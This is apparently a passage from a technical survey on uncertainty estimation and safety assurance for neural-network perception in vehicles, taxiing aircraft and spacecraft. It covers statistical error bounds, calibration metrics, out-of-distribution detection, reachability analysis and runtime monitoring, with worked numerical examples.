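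Small groups are a problem for wrappers too. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) divides the operational design domain by conditions such as weather and light, and keeps a separate record for each combination. Its study of an object detector on road scenes had 4,242 cases for clear days but only 22 for foggy dawns. Even with no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be 12.7% for 22 independent cases, compared with 0.07% for 4,242, a difference that a pooled failure rate would hide.

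Herd and colleagues replace confidence bounds with a Bayesian calculation that gives each situation an uncertainty value of W/(n + W), where n is the number of cases and W is the weight of the prior. With W = 2, the value is 8.3% for the foggy dawns and 0.05% for the clear days. The calculation can use field data as they arrive, even when it is uncertain which situation the system was in. But its results depend on the prior, so they are estimates without a guaranteed error rate.

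### Dependent test cases

All the bounds in this family can fail if engineers count related cases as independent. For example, 100 taxi runs of 30 seconds at 30 images a second produce 90,000 images. If the errors of any two images in the same run have a correlation of 0.5, those images estimate the average error rate only as precisely as 200 independent images would. The safest approach is to count each run as one case, as Fremont and colleagues did.

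The traffic-sign wrapper shows how large the effect could be. Its calibration data came from 392 series of photographs, each of one physical sign. The team added 28 realistic combinations of weather and other image defects to each series and used ten images from each version, for a total of about 110,000 images. An exact binomial bound of 0.72% at 99.9% confidence needs at least 956 independent cases, even if none of them fails. If all the images of a sign succeeded or failed together, there would be only 392 independent cases, and the bound would be 1.7% even with no failures. The real case is better than this because the weather conditions differ, and the bounds showed no overconfidence on another 392 series built the same way.

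In a more extreme medical example, *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) calibrated wrappers for blood-cell classifiers with 2.3 million measurements from only 33 donors. If a classifier has difficulty with one donor's blood, thousands of errors may share that cause.

Dependence also matters when a system combines several predictions. If two images of a sign each have an error probability of 5%, the probability that both are wrong is 0.25% only if the errors are independent, and a dirty lens affects both images. Groß and colleagues tested multiplying the probabilities in this way, and it was by far the most overconfident of the methods they compared. Dependence is also a problem for conformal prediction. Shu's calibration counts each vehicle as a sample, but vehicles at the same junction react to one another, so their errors may not be exchangeable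 with those of a vehicle in a new scene.

### Reused test data

Suppose a team builds 20 versions of a network, each with a true failure probability of 0.001, and gives each version its own 2,995 random tests. There is a 64% chance that at least one version passes all its tests. If the team reports only that version, the claimed 95% confidence is false. To keep the overall error rate at 5%, the team could require each version to pass 5,989 tests without a failure.

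*Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) considers the case where developers have already tuned a classifier to pass a zero-failure test. If developers retrain a network on the failures that a test revealed, the same test no longer provides independent evidence, and they need new cases. Conformal thresholds and wrappers also need separate data. A network usually makes smaller errors on its training images, so calibrating on those images makes the intervals too narrow. Michelmore and colleagues set their warning thresholds after watching simulated runs, so a valid bound on the finished system has to use different runs.

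A less obvious form of reuse is choosing when to stop testing based on the results. An engineer who starts again after every failure will eventually get 2,995 successes in a row with any network that sometimes succeeds. Sequential methods remain valid no matter when engineers check the results. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* uses one and finds that it increases the number of tests by only a small factor.

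### Changed conditions

A sample provides a guarantee only for the distribution it came from. Let d be the largest difference between the probabilities that the test distribution and the operating distribution give to any set of cases. Then

failure probability in operation ≤ failure probability in testing + d

If testing has established a limit of 0.1% but the test and operating distributions differ by 1%, the limit in operation is 1.1%. Running millions more tests is therefore of little use if nobody knows how well they match the intended conditions. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* notes that engineers' existing test cases often do not follow the operating distribution.

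If only the mix of situations changes, engineers can use separate error bounds for each situation to calculate a new overall bound without more testing. They cannot do this with a single pooled failure rate or conformal threshold. Suppose the error probability is at most 0.1% on dry roads and 2% in rain. The overall bound is 0.29% if it rains 10% of the time and 0.86% if it rains 40% of the time.

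If the network's behaviour within a situation changes, for example because of a new camera, the old bounds no longer apply. A wrapper's scope check can detect changes only in the factors its designers included, and the traffic-sign study left out that check because all its data came from the intended conditions. Shu and colleagues propose updating the conformal thresholds during operation, using roadside sensors to record where vehicles actually went, but they have not tested this. The updates would also come too late for the first vehicles that encounter the new conditions.

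## Reliability of uncertainty estimates in unfamiliar conditions

A bound computed from test samples holds only for the conditions in which the samples were collected. An uncertainty estimate for each prediction could still help in other conditions if it rises when the network makes more errors. Engineers test this by running the network in different weather, with different sensors or in different locations, and comparing its errors with its uncertainty estimates. The result can depend on which score they use for the comparison.

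### Scores for an uncertainty estimate

Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 images and gives each label one of three confidence values:

| Confidence | Images | Correct labels | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 700 | 665 | 0.95 | 0.04 |
| 0.80 | 200 | 140 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 0.60 | 100 | 45 | 0.45 | 0.15 |

The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of images:

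0.7 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.063

An engineer could recalibrate the classifier by replacing its three confidence values with 0.95, 0.70 and 0.45. The calibration error on these images would then be zero. But 35 of the 700 most confident labels would still be wrong, and they would have the same confidence value as the 665 correct ones.

A classifier that is right 85% of the time and gives every label a confidence of 0.85 is perfectly calibrated but useless for finding errors. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) make this point in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* and therefore also use two scores that reward informative probabilities. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one. The negative log-likelihood is the average of −log q, where q is the probability that the classifier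 gave to what actually happened. Lower is better for both. Before recalibration, the classifier in the table has a Brier score of 0.105 and a negative log-likelihood of 0.37, while the constant classifier has 0.128 and 0.42. Both scores therefore rate the constant classifier as worse, despite its perfect calibration.

Negative log-likelihood penalizes confident errors more heavily than the Brier score does. A wrong label given with 0.99 confidence adds 4.6 to the negative log-likelihood, and one given with 0.999999 confidence adds 13.8. The Brier score adds at most 1 in either case.

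Another test discards the most uncertain cases and counts the errors that remain. In the table, discarding the 300 labels with confidence below 0.99 removes 115 of the 150 errors. With the constant classifier, an engineer could only discard labels at random, which would remove about 45. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises this test over all thresholds. It is the probability that a randomly chosen error has a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen correct answer, with ties counting half. The classifier in the table has an AUROC of 0.79 and the constant one 0.5. Recalibrating the first classifier leaves its AUROC at 0.79, because it doesn't change the order of the labels by confidence.

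Aravantinos and Schlicht, in *Making the Relationship between Uncertainty Estimation and Safety Less Uncertain* (2020), consider error detection the most promising way to judge an uncertainty estimate for safety. A fault is either present or absent, so they would set a threshold and measure the share of faults it catches, which car-safety engineers call diagnostic coverage. In their example, the threshold catches 77% of faults but also rejects 185 correct labels. They would also measure coverage separately for each kind of fault, such as mistaking a pedestrian for a car, because some faults are more dangerous than others.

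Interval coverage is the equivalent of calibration for numerical outputs. *Query2Uncertainty* measures it with the miscalibration area, the average gap between stated and actual coverage over all levels from 0% to 100%. If the errors are normally distributed and every predicted standard deviation is half the correct size, a 95% interval contains the true value only 67% of the time, and the miscalibration area is 0.205.

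### Errors that sensor noise cannot reveal

Let f be a network with fixed weights, x an input, z the sensor noise and y the correct answer. The average squared error has two parts:

average of (f(x + z) − y)² = variance of f(x + z) + (average of f(x + z) − y)²

Moment propagation calculates the average and variance of f(x + z). Neither depends on y, so even an exact calculation doesn't show whether the network has learned the right function. For example, a network that returned "2 metres" for every image would have an output variance of zero, however far the aircraft was from the centreline. An unfamiliar image can have a similar effect if it leaves most of the ReLU units switched off, because the noise then barely changes the output. The calculated uncertainty may therefore fall while the error grows.

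Methods that vary the weights, such as dropout and ensembles, have a better chance of detecting errors on objects absent from the training images, because versions of the network with different weights may give different outputs for such objects. But they can also all give the same wrong output, as in Chavare's crash tests, so only experiments can show how often their outputs differ.

### The 2019 comparison

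Ovadia and his colleagues at Google and DeepMind ran the first large comparison under changed conditions. They trained classifiers on ordinary photographs and tested them on versions with 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, each at five strengths. The table gives the expected calibration error over these 80 versions. The upper quartile is the value that a quarter of the versions exceeded.

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
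|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Last-layer dropout | 0.136 | 0.292 | 0.071 | 0.123 |
| Dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Temperature scaling recalibrates a network by dividing its class scores by a constant, chosen on held-out data, before converting them to probabilities. This method worked well for mild distortions, but ensembles were clearly better for severe ones. Networks with twice as many filters were no better calibrated, so the ensembles' advantage did not come simply from their size. Dropout applied only to the last layer did no better than the ordinary network on CIFAR-10, which fits the weakness of last-layer methods described earlier.

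The ranking was different on advertising data with scrambled categories, where dropout had a median calibration error of 0.085, compared with 0.097 for the ordinary network, 0.100 for the ensemble and 0.113 for temperature scaling. Recalibrating the network with temperature scaling therefore increased its calibration error.

Completely unfamiliar inputs were harder still. When Ovadia and colleagues showed digit classifiers pictures from a different dataset, most methods gave confident answers, though none could be correct. They also trained networks to recognise ten classes of bacteria from DNA, then tested them on sequences from those classes mixed with sequences from 60 others. Ensembles did best, but fewer than 65% of the predictions they made with at least 90% confidence were correct. Varying the weights therefore helped with unfamiliar inputs, but not enough for a vehicle to rely on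 high confidence alone.

### Recent tests on driving data

*Query2Uncertainty* reports 2026 tests on nuScenes, a set of recorded drives in Boston and Singapore. One detector was trained on camera images and another on laser-scanner (LiDAR) data. After training, the data were corrupted with effects such as snow, fog, darkness and missing laser beams. The table gives the calibration error for detections in per cent, averaged over the object classes so that rare classes count as much as common ones. Isotonic regression recalibrates a detector by fitting a rising step function from stated confidence to observed precision, here separately for each class.

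| Method | Camera, clean | Camera, corrupted | LiDAR, clean | LiDAR, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncalibrated detector | 8.6 | 13.0 | 15.5 | 22.5 |
| Dropout, six passes | 9.5 | – | 16.5 | – |
| Ensemble of six | 9.1 | – | 16.0 | – |
| Isotonic regression | 3.0 | 7.4 | 1.9 | 7.1 |
| Isotonic regression with feature density | 3.0 | 7.2 | 1.8 | 6.9 |

On clean data, dropout and the ensemble were slightly worse calibrated than a single uncalibrated detector. The difference was much larger for box positions. The camera detector's single-pass variance output had a miscalibration area of 4.4%, compared with 28.9% for the ensemble and 35.9% for dropout. If the errors were normal and each method's standard deviations were all too small by a constant factor, the last two areas would mean that the ensemble's standard deviations were about a third of the correct size and dropout's less than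 a quarter.

The team tested the ensemble and dropout only on clean data, so this comparison does not show that single-pass methods are better in unfamiliar conditions. The team also calculated the position uncertainty of the ensemble and dropout from the scatter of the boxes alone, without adding a noise variance predicted by each network, and merging the boxes caused further errors in crowded scenes. The single-pass variances stayed fairly well calibrated on corrupted data. Their miscalibration area rose from 4.4% to 5.1% for the camera and from 4.7% to 6.4% for LiDAR.

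Labelling every pixel of a road scene avoids the problem of merging boxes, but ensembles don't always perform best at this task either. *Torch-Uncertainty* (2025), which presents a software library for comparing uncertainty methods, reports that an ensemble of four networks labelled images in the MUAD driving dataset most accurately but was less well calibrated than a single network. The paper attributes this to the altered training images used to make the networks more robust. In a test that discarded the least certain 20% of predictions, 1.72% of the remaining predictions were wrong using dropout with ten passes, compared with 1.20% for the single network.

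Smith and Ferrie (2026), in *U-SEG*, changed one factor at a time to see which ones matter. They tested networks trained on one dataset with images from another, using real street scenes from Cityscapes and simulated ones from VIPER. They compared a single pass with three alternatives: dropout, predictions from flipped or otherwise altered copies of the image, and predictions from earlier video frames. To test unfamiliar objects, they used pairs of images that were identical except that one contained an added object of an unknown class, which should raise the uncertainty of the whole image.

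Sampling improved on the single pass by up to about 75% in some cases and did much worse in others, depending on the dataset, network and task. Combining several kinds of samples helped most with calibration, but otherwise did not beat simpler methods. Smith and Ferrie conclude that a single pass is adequate for some tasks and that sampling brings large gains only under the right conditions. An engineer therefore can't assume that an ensemble or dropout will detect unfamiliar objects just because it did so with another network or dataset.

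### Confident errors and recalibration

Aravantinos and Schlicht trace overconfidence partly to training, which rewards a classifier for putting all the probability on the correct class. The way a ReLU network extrapolates can make this worse. Suppose a two-class classifier trained on inputs x between −1 and 1 has learned a difference in class scores of 2x. Its confidence is then 1/(1 + e⁻²ˣ), which is 88% at x = 1 and 99.995% at x = 5, far outside the training data. Temperature scaling with a constant of 2 reduces these values to 73% and 99.3%, so the classifier is still more confident far outside the training data than within it.

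Recalibration is nevertheless useful. On corrupted nuScenes data, isotonic regression reduced the camera detector's calibration error from 13.0% to 7.4% and the LiDAR detector's from 22.5% to 7.1%. These are substantial improvements, although *Query2Uncertainty* describes recalibrated detectors under corruption as close to uncalibrated ones. The remaining errors were still well above those on clean data, which were 3.0% and 1.9% after recalibration. A safety case that quotes the clean-data figures would therefore understate the calibration error in snow or fog.

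Much of the benefit came from calibrating each class separately. A single correction for all classes left the camera detector's error at 7.5% on clean data, because frequent classes such as cars dominated the fit. When the camera detector was trained and calibrated in Boston and tested in Singapore, isotonic regression reduced the calibration error from 10.1% to 5.1%. Temperature scaling of the position variances helped less, reducing the miscalibration area from 10.1% to 8.6%.

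### Separate detectors of unfamiliar inputs

Another approach is to measure directly how much an input resembles the training data. The detector in *Query2Uncertainty* describes each possible object with 256 numbers, called features. *Query2Uncertainty* fits a probability density to the features of training objects that the detector found correctly. A low density for a new object means that its features are unusual. The densities drifted downwards as the team made the test images brighter.

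The team then used the density to adjust the recalibration, trusting the confidence less for unusual objects. The gain was clearest when moving from Boston to Singapore, where the calibration error fell from 5.1% with ordinary isotonic regression to 3.6%. Under corruption, the average gain was small and depended on the kind of corruption. The camera's calibration error fell from 8.4% to 6.5% in darkness but rose from 5.9% to 6.9% in fog. For LiDAR in snow, the calibration error for confidence rose from 7.4% to 9.0%, while the miscalibration area for position fell from 4.5% to 2.2%.

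The adjustment is also limited by design. For the camera detector, the density can raise a position variance by at most 30%, which widens the standard deviation by 14%. The limit prevents extreme corrections, but an object unlike anything in the training data gets an error bar only slightly wider than a familiar object does. The density could instead trigger a separate alarm, though the experiments did not measure how many detection errors it would catch.

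False alarms are another difficulty. Suppose a monitor flags 95% of unfamiliar images and 5% of familiar ones. If one image in a thousand is unfamiliar, about 98% of its alarms are false. The network will also handle some of the correctly flagged images well, since, as Dario and colleagues noted, it is not always wrong on unfamiliar images. And a density attached to detections can't warn about an object that the detector has missed.

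The density model also takes time to run, needing 9 milliseconds for 300 objects on a data-centre graphics processor. A simpler model needed 0.6 milliseconds and was almost as accurate.

### LiDAR performance targets across triggering conditions

Safety requirements often limit errors, and a system can meet such a limit by rejecting uncertain detections. In *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, Patel and Jung test whether a rejection threshold chosen in one condition still meets the limit in another. They treat rain and long distance as possible triggering conditions, which are circumstances that can provoke unsafe behaviour.

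Their detector is the four-network ensemble described earlier. They calculate two uncertainty values for each detection:

- The spatial value is 1 minus the average overlap between pairs of boxes from different networks. If every pair overlaps by 80%, it is 0.2.
- The existence value is 1 minus the average confidence, counting a network that missed the car as zero. If three networks have confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 and the fourth misses the car, it is 0.4.

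The performance target limits the share of wrong detections among those accepted in each scan, averaged over scans. Patel and Jung first choose a threshold using a statistical procedure that has at most a 5% chance of picking one that breaks the limit. They apply the same threshold in the new condition and calculate a 95% confidence interval for the share of wrong detections there. If the whole interval lies within the limit, the target is "applicable" in that condition. If the whole interval lies above the limit, the target is "not applicable". Otherwise, the result is "not determined".

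They used the KITTI and nuScenes driving datasets and repeated the test with five random divisions of the data. With a limit of 10%, thresholds chosen at short distance or in clear weather failed at long distance and in rain for at least one uncertainty value, in at least four of the five divisions. In the opposite directions they always passed. The table shows what changed in four of the transfers that failed:

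| Change of condition | Uncertainty value | AUROC | Wrong detections before rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near to far, KITTI | Spatial | 0.915 → 0.845 | 34% → 76% |
| Near to far, nuScenes | Spatial | 0.729 → 0.655 | 19% → 51% |
| Clear to rain, nuScenes | Existence | 0.844 → 0.856 | 33% → 42% |
| nuScenes to KITTI | Spatial | 0.749 → 0.905 | 35% → 55% |

In rain, the AUROC did not fall, but the average share of wrong detections among those accepted rose from 9% to 17%. This can happen when a larger share of all detections is wrong. Suppose a threshold accepts 60% of correct detections and 10% of wrong ones in any weather. If 33% of all detections are wrong, 7.6% of the accepted ones are wrong. If 42% are wrong, the figure rises to 10.8%, which exceeds the limit even though the uncertainty value separates correct from wrong detections as well as before. In the real data, the wrong detections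 were also spread differently over the scans, which raised the average further.

The transfer from nuScenes to KITTI failed for a different reason. Each dataset had its own trained detector, and the spatial values of correct detections were typically 0.12 on KITTI and 0.23 on nuScenes. The nuScenes threshold was therefore too lenient for KITTI, where it accepted about 25% of the wrong detections, compared with 8% on nuScenes. This was the only transfer that failed in all five divisions at the stricter limit of 1%, although an engineer who looked only at the AUROC would have expected an improvement.

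Even a transferred threshold that meets the 1% limit may not be useful, because those that met it accepted at most 29% of the correct detections. A scan with no accepted detections counts as having no wrong ones, so a system can meet the target by rejecting nearly every car. Patel and Jung therefore call for a second target on missed objects.

All these results assume that scans are independent, but successive scans show the same cars on the same road. When Patel and Jung instead counted each recorded sequence as one case, only 5 of the 240 results were conclusive, all of them passes at the 10% limit. The failures in rain and at long distance are therefore plausible warnings, but not statistically established. The rainy scenes also came from different places with different traffic, so rain may not have caused the whole change.

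Patel and Jung conclude that meeting a target in one condition counts as evidence for a second condition only after a test in the second. They say the test report should include the share of correct detections accepted and the number of independent sequences. For a limit of 1%, each condition needs at least 299 sequences to choose the threshold and another 368 to test it, even if none contains an accepted wrong detection. The nuScenes validation set has only 24 daytime sequences in rain, too few for either step.

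## From one uncertain prediction to the behaviour of the vehicle

A tracker combines a network's outputs over time, a planner chooses a path, and a controller turns the path into steering and braking commands. Each step can reduce or enlarge an error.

### From the camera to the steering angle

The usual tracker is a Kalman filter. It predicts the vehicle's position from its last known movement, then corrects the prediction with the new measurement:

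new estimate = prediction + g × (measurement − prediction)

The gain g is the prediction variance divided by the sum of the prediction and measurement variances. Suppose the filter predicts that an aircraft is 2.0 m from the centreline, with a standard deviation of 0.3 m, and the camera network estimates 2.6 m. If the network outputs a standard deviation of 0.3 m, g is 0.5 and the new estimate is 2.3 m. If it outputs a standard deviation of 0.6 m, g is 0.2 and the new estimate is 2.12 m. The filter therefore gives the network's errors too much weight when the network's standard deviation is too low.

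As Valentin and colleagues point out, a Kalman filter also assumes that the noise has a known variance and is independent from one measurement to the next. If ten independent measurements each have a standard deviation of 0.3 m, their average has a standard deviation of about 0.09 m. If a shadow shifts all ten by the same amount, their average is as uncertain as a single measurement, but the filter still calculates about 0.09 m.

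The taxiing controller described earlier then computes the steering angle φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ from the estimated position p and heading θ, so

Var(φ) = 0.74² Var(p) + 0.44² Var(θ) + 2 × 0.74 × 0.44 × Cov(p, θ)

Suppose the standard deviations are 0.5 m and 1°. The steering angle then has a standard deviation of 0.57° if the two errors are independent, 0.77° if their correlation is 0.8, and 0.26° if it is −0.8. Methods that use only variances can't distinguish these cases.

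### What a single confidence score leaves out

Suppose a car's network is 90% confident that a pedestrian is standing on the pavement. The car can drive on if the other 10% corresponds to a position half a metre further from the road, but it should brake if the other 10% corresponds to a position in the car's lane. The confidence score is 0.9 in both cases, so a planner that receives only the score can't choose correctly.

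A mean and variance can also hide the fact that a prediction has two separate likely values. If a network guiding a taxiing aircraft can't tell which of two painted lines is the centreline, the aircraft may be 2 m to the left of it or 2 m to the right, with equal probability. The mean offset is zero, so the controller steers straight ahead, although the aircraft is off the centreline in both cases. A planner given the full distribution could stop the aircraft until a later image shows which line is the centreline.

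Some designs therefore pass more information on. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) trains a Bayesian neural network to take the output of a perception system and return a distribution over the true states that could have produced it. *Safe Adaptive Cruise Control Under Perception Uncertainty* (Li, Girard and Kolmanovsky, 2024) combines an ensemble with conformal prediction to estimate a car's situation from camera images and quantify the uncertainty of that estimate. Its controller uses tube model predictive control, which plans a path surrounded by a margin and keeps the whole margin safe. For example, if the estimated gap to the car in front is 30 m, with an error of up to 2 m, the planner has to assume 28 m.

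### From an error bound to a reachable set

A reachable set contains every state that the vehicle can enter within a given time. If no state in it is unsafe, the vehicle is safe for that time. For a simple example, suppose a controller removes 20% of the estimated offset from the centreline at each step. If the true offset is x, the perception error is e and the wind pushes the aircraft by w, the next offset is

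x − 0.2(x + e) + w = 0.8x − 0.2e + w

Let the perception error be at most η metres and the wind's push at most 0.1 m. An aircraft that starts within r metres of the line is then within 0.8r + 0.2η + 0.1 metres of it after one step. With η = 1, an aircraft inside Boeing's 1.5 m limit stays inside it forever, because 0.8 × 1.5 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 1.5. With η = 1.2, it could be 1.54 m away after one step. This controller can therefore tolerate a perception error of at most 1 m.

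*Bounding Perception Neural Network Uncertainty for Safe Control of Autonomous Systems* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2021) applies this idea to linear systems with several state variables. The method uses interval methods and tighter refinements to bound the network's output for all inputs within a stated distance of the observed one. It then uses the width of the resulting range as the perception error η and computes the reachable set step by step.

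To link the two stages, Wang and colleagues make the strong assumption that the network is exactly right whenever its input is free of noise. They say that their method extends easily to an inaccurate network if its inaccuracy can be bounded, but that finding such a bound is very hard in general. TaxiNet failed at a runway intersection in clean simulated images, and the method would not account for such errors.

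### Tests on a digit classifier and a motor

The team tested the two stages separately, on unrelated systems. For perception, they used small networks that decide whether a handwritten digit is even (output near 0) or odd (output near 1), and let every pixel vary by up to 0.01. In one version, the output could change by an average of about 0.1 in either direction over 100 images, and by 0.29 for the worst image. These changes are large given that even and odd are only 1 apart, and the team attributes their size to bounds that are wider than necessary.

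For control, they used an electric motor whose speed and current must both stay between −0.5 and 0.5. They started it at an estimated 0.45 for each, with a perception error of up to 0.05, and computed the reachable set for 15 steps of 20 milliseconds. All four controllers they tried are stable, meaning that deviations eventually die out, but stability doesn't guarantee that the motor stays within its limits along the way, and they could verify only three controllers as safe. With the fourth, the motor's equations show that the current at first rises from this starting point, enough to exceed the limit.

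In a further test, one of the verified controllers was provably safe for errors of up to 0.05 but not for errors of 0.1 or more. Wang and colleagues suggest that such results could help engineers choose a perception network. However, this threshold follows from the starting point. If the estimate is 0.45 and the error is 0.1, the true value may already be 0.55, which is unsafe before the controller acts. To find the error that the controller tolerates in general, the team would have to repeat the calculation from many starting points.

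A follow-up, *Efficient Global Robustness Certification of Neural Networks via Interleaving Twin-Network Encoding* (2022), bounds the output change over a whole region of inputs instead of around one image. It represents two copies of the network side by side and bounds how far apart their outputs can be when their inputs are close. Engineers can use such a bound before deployment, though it too covers only the effect of input changes.

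### Error bounds that vary with the vehicle's position

A single value of η has to cover the worst situation. If a taxiing network is accurate to 0.3 m on most of the runway but only to 1.2 m near an intersection, η must be 1.2 m, and the controller in the example above fails the check everywhere. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Waite, Geng and colleagues, 2025) therefore lets the bound depend on the vehicle's state. The method computes the bounds with conformal prediction and chooses how they vary between states to make the resulting safety guarantee as tight as possible. It gave tighter guarantees than earlier methods on the mountain car, a standard test problem in which an underpowered car has to climb out of a valley.

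The more often a vehicle relies on a conformal bound, the more likely the error is to exceed it at least once. A ten-second drive at 30 images a second has 300 images. Suppose engineers want the error to exceed its bound in at most 5% of drives. If they add up the violation rates for the individual images, they can allow only one violation in 6,000 images, which requires at least 5,999 calibration images. They can instead score each calibration drive by its largest error, which requires at least 19 drives. These drives must use the same controller as the finished vehicle, because a different controller would take the vehicle to different places and produce different images.

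Reachable sets also take time to compute. *Assured runtime monitoring and planning* (Yel, Carpenter and colleagues, 2020) describes reachability analysis as powerful but hard to run during operation, especially for vehicles with complicated dynamics. A control barrier function needs less computation because it checks only the next command. It uses a function h that is positive in safe states and zero at their boundary, such as 1.5 m minus the distance from the centreline, and allows h to fall only slowly when h is small. *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Dean, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) adds a margin for perception error to this rule, calculates how much error a system can tolerate, and tests the method on a simulated Segway.

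The margin protects the vehicle only while the error stays below the assumed bound. *ATOM-CBF* (2025) uses epistemic uncertainty estimates to adapt to larger perception errors on unfamiliar inputs. Its protection therefore depends on those estimates rising when the errors do, and earlier tests showed that they do not always rise.

### Guidance networks for spacecraft

A similar problem arises in spacecraft control, where a guidance and control network takes the craft's position, speed and mass instead of camera images and directly returns the thrust. *Certifying Guidance & Control Networks* (Origer, Izzo and colleagues, 2024), from the European Space Agency and the University of Surrey, studies three such networks. One steers a spacecraft from the asteroid belt towards a planet, one lands on the asteroid Psyche, and one flies a racing drone through a gate. Each has two hidden layers of 32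 units and fewer than 2,800 parameters.

The team wants to check, for example, that when the spacecraft is 1 km above the asteroid, its speed is at most 15 m/s in at least 95% of cases, given a 5% uncertainty in its initial mass. Nobody knows in advance when the spacecraft will reach that altitude, so a formula for its state after a fixed time is of little use. The team instead calculates its state when it reaches 1 km. They call the set of all states in which an event occurs the event manifold. In this example, it contains every state at an altitude of 1 km.

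A simple example without a network shows the method. Suppose a craft approaches at 5 m/s and brakes at 0.08 m/s² for 100 m. Its final speed is √(5² − 2 × 0.08 × 100) = 3 m/s. If its initial speed is higher by δ, the final speed is

√((5 + δ)² − 16) ≈ 3 + 1.67δ − 0.30δ²

The polynomial on the right is a Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a chosen point. It gives the final speed without the arrival time. In the real study, software computes the expansion for the whole controlled flight, solves it for the time of the event, and substitutes that time back into the expansion.

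Engineers can use the polynomial to calculate the mean and variance of the final speed from the averages of δ, δ² and higher powers. These averages are the successive derivatives, at t = 0, of the moment generating function of δ, which is the average of eᵗᵟ. If δ is uniform between −0.3 and 0.3, the average of δ² is 0.03, and the final speed has a mean of about 2.99 m/s and a standard deviation of about 0.29 m/s.

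The expansion works only within a certain distance of the planned flight. In the example that distance is 1 m/s, because a craft that starts more than 1 m/s too slow stops before it reaches the event. Origer and colleagues estimate this distance from the sizes of the coefficients, using the Cauchy–Hadamard theorem. They call the results confidence bounds, but the bounds have no stated error rate, so they are not confidence bounds in the statistical sense. They are also not guaranteed, because the theorem needs infinitely many terms and the team computed only seven or eight orders. Each bound applies only when one quantity, such as mass, changes and all the others stay at their planned values.

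For the landing requirement, the team calculated the mean and covariance of the velocity and assumed a normal distribution. Under that assumption, the speed was at most 15 m/s in 98% of cases. A follow-up, *High-order expansion of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations flows* (2025), reports a similar calculation for a comet landing. The speed requirement was met in 99.76% of cases, which the paper describes as certifying the requirement.

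### Simulation and the same requirement

Origer and colleagues argue that Monte Carlo simulation alone may not be enough to certify such networks, because running many simulations takes a long time and still gives no rigorous answer about a state the network has never encountered. They acknowledge that simulation can produce the same results as their method.

They are right that no finite number of simulation runs covers every state. But their polynomial doesn't solve this problem, because it has no proven limit on the terms left out. The step from mean and covariance to 98% is also weak. With a mean speed of about 10.5 m/s and a standard deviation of about 2 m/s, Cantelli's inequality, which holds for any distribution, guarantees only 84%, short of the required 95%. But the mass is the only uncertain quantity, and it has a uniform distribution. If the speed changed in proportion to the mass,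 it would never exceed about 14 m/s, and every landing would pass.

The team's simulations support the more favourable answer. The team varied the mass at random in 10,000 simulated landings, over a wider range than 5%, and the speed never exceeded 15 m/s. They put the tolerable change in mass at 65 kg either way, compared with 18 kg in the requirement. If the simulated masses were spread evenly over the 65 kg range, about 2,700 runs fell within the requirement's range, and a 2% failure rate would have produced about 54 failures among them. The missing 2% therefore probably comes from the assumption of a normal distribution.

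For this requirement, simulation provides stronger evidence with less effort. If 59 independent runs all succeed, an engineer can state with 95% confidence that at least 95% of landings meet the limit. Simulation can also vary all the quantities together and include faults such as a stuck thruster. The polynomial is useful for other purposes, such as showing which initial error affects the landing most or recalculating the result for a new mass distribution without more simulations. It could provide a guarantee only with a proven bound on its error, which methods called Taylor models can supply.

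### Ten wrong frames in a row

Vehicles usually don't react to a single wrong image, so an engineer may want to know the probability of ten wrong images in a row. Suppose each image has an error probability of 0.001. If the errors are independent, the probability that ten given images are all wrong is 0.001¹⁰, or 10⁻³⁰. If the errors always occur together because of a single cause, such as dirt on the lens, the probability is still 0.001.

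Real systems lie in between, but even a little dependence makes ten wrong images in a row far more likely. If only 1% of the errors come from a cause that lasts for all ten images, the probability is at least 0.00001, which is 10²⁵ times the figure for independent errors. If each wrong image has a 90% chance of being followed by another, the probability is 0.001 × 0.9⁹, or about 0.0004.

The average error rate doesn't show whether errors are scattered or consecutive. At 30 images a second, an error probability of 0.001 per image means 108 wrong predictions an hour. If they are scattered, each lasts a thirtieth of a second and barely moves the vehicle, but if they are consecutive, the vehicle steers wrongly for 3.6 seconds. A safety case therefore needs to record how long errors last as well as how often they occur.

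Using different sensors can remove some common causes of failure. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Ensemble Bayesian Decision Making with Redundant Deep Perceptual Control Policies*, trained several Bayesian networks to drive a vehicle from different sensor inputs and combined them according to their uncertainty. A single network could complete the track, but it crashed when its input contained unforeseen noise. Separate sensors help less when the same condition affects them all. Heavy fog, for example, can degrade both a camera and a laser scanner.

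### NASA's monitor for a taxiing aircraft

A runtime monitor has to detect lasting errors without reacting to every brief one. *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components* (He, Schumann and Yu, 2022) describes an architecture from NASA and Boeing for a neural network that, like TaxiNet, estimates a taxiing aircraft's position and heading. During development, a program called SYSAI runs the system in a flight simulator and learns the boundary between safe and unsafe conditions. In operation, a monitor called R2U2 checks the network's outputs and other signals, typically once or ten times a second. If it finds a serious violation, it switches from the network to a fallback, which may estimate the position from speed and direction alone, or stop the aircraft and contact a remote operator.

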